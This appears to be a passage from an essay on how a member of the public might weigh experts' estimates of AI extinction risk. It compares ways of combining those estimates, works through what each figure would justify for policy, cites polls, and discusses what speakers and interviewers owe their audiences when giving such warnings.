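| Ignores it | 0.1% | 1 |
| Averages the log-odds | 1.0% | 10.5 |
| Averages the probabilities | 5.05% | 53 |
| Defers | 10% | 111 |

People at AI companies might well give such warnings even if the danger were small, if they were worried when they joined and their colleagues were worried too. Or they might have seen something that would worry anyone. The listener can't tell which from the warning, and she has no list of past warnings to consult.

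So she can't use the total evidence view to choose between these results, because it requires weighing each opinion by its reliability, and nobody knows how reliable either is. Bokros's proposal, to respond in whatever way will make a layperson's beliefs most accurate, doesn't help either, since human extinction can't happen repeatedly and no one will be able to compare how accurate the methods are over many cases.

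Part of her difficulty is that she has almost no evidence of her own. If she bases her 0.1% on the thought that nothing like this has ever happened, Hubinger has certainly heard it. The patient whose doctor had already asked about the washing powder did best to adopt the doctor's figure, but he had good reason to think the doctor could judge what he told her better than he could. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether Hubinger can judge the listener's evidence better than she can.

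### What each figure would justify

The gap between 0.1% and 10% matters less for some decisions than others. Even at 10%, she should keep paying into her pension, because she is 90% likely to need the money.

Public policy is different because so many lives are involved. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk in a world of eight billion people. If she multiplies deaths by their probability, as the shipowner should have, the measure saves on average 800,000 lives at a risk of 0.1%, 8.3 million at 1.0% (the log-odds average), 40.4 million at 5.05% (the ordinary average) and 80 million at 10% (deference). If the measure caused fewer than 800,000 deaths, say by delaying new medicines, it would be worth adopting at any of these figures. If it caused five million, it would be worth adopting only at 1.0% or above. At 20 million deaths it would be worth adopting only at 5.05% or 10%,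 and at 60 million only at 10%.

She can therefore support measures with small drawbacks without settling what she believes. This may be why the public agrees much more about remedies than about risks. Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, though only 37% thought that AI posed a significant risk to humanity or would almost certainly destroy it. At least 11% therefore wanted a pause without rating the risk that high, and they may have thought the risk was still enough to justify a pause's drawbacks.

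The arithmetic is somewhat suspect because the tenth is a guess, multiplied by another guess. A measure might also increase the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic controls on AI would make things much worse if it turns out to be a normal technology. The same method could also justify spending a fortune on defences against an alien invasion, if someone talked her into a 0.1% chance of one.

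In an essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge such measures without starting from a probability. They say a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, if it falls on people who wouldn't themselves cause the harm, and if it bypasses normal government, as an emergency decree does. Safety standards that a legislature has debated and passed would need much less justification than a ban by decree. The listener can use this to decide which options to consider first, but not where to stop. For that she would still need some idea of how likely the danger is, and it is as unclear how a legislature should estimate that as how she should.

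### What speakers owe

Moran thinks that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. That is hard to do with a probability, since a person who says 10% can claim to have been right whatever happens. But speakers can take responsibility for how they present the number. Hubinger could say whether his figure came from a calculation or a feeling, and how far he would move it if someone he respected said 1%. Coxon was most useful as a witness when he reported what his colleagues said in private, because he was there to hear it. If he thinks his work on pretraining taught him little about the chance of extinction, he would have helped his listeners by saying so.

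Interviewers share some of this responsibility. The *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire answered Hinton with "Wow. Oh my god." If she had asked how anyone could work out such a number, viewers would have learned something about how much weight to give it.

People who dismiss the warnings make claims too. According to ABC News, President Trump has called them a "hoax". That is a claim about what the speakers really believe, and it needs evidence. Alexander has collected a good deal of evidence against it. Talking Points Memo describes left-leaning critics who similarly said that the companies were only trying to scare people. Telling the public not to worry is also a forecast. Someone who says the risk is negligible should explain why, just as someone who says it is 10% should, and the lack of any good method for estimating the risk weakens both claims. Marcus is fairly even-handed about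 this. In the same post he refuses to take the word of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, who wanted to reassure people, or of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to frighten them.

If Coxon is right, some executives tell the public less than they tell their colleagues. They may be afraid of causing a panic or looking foolish. A listener who trusts them will estimate the risk as lower than they do, and she has no way to correct her estimate. A doctor who feared the worst but told a patient's family only what sounded sensible would deceive them, even if everything she said was true.
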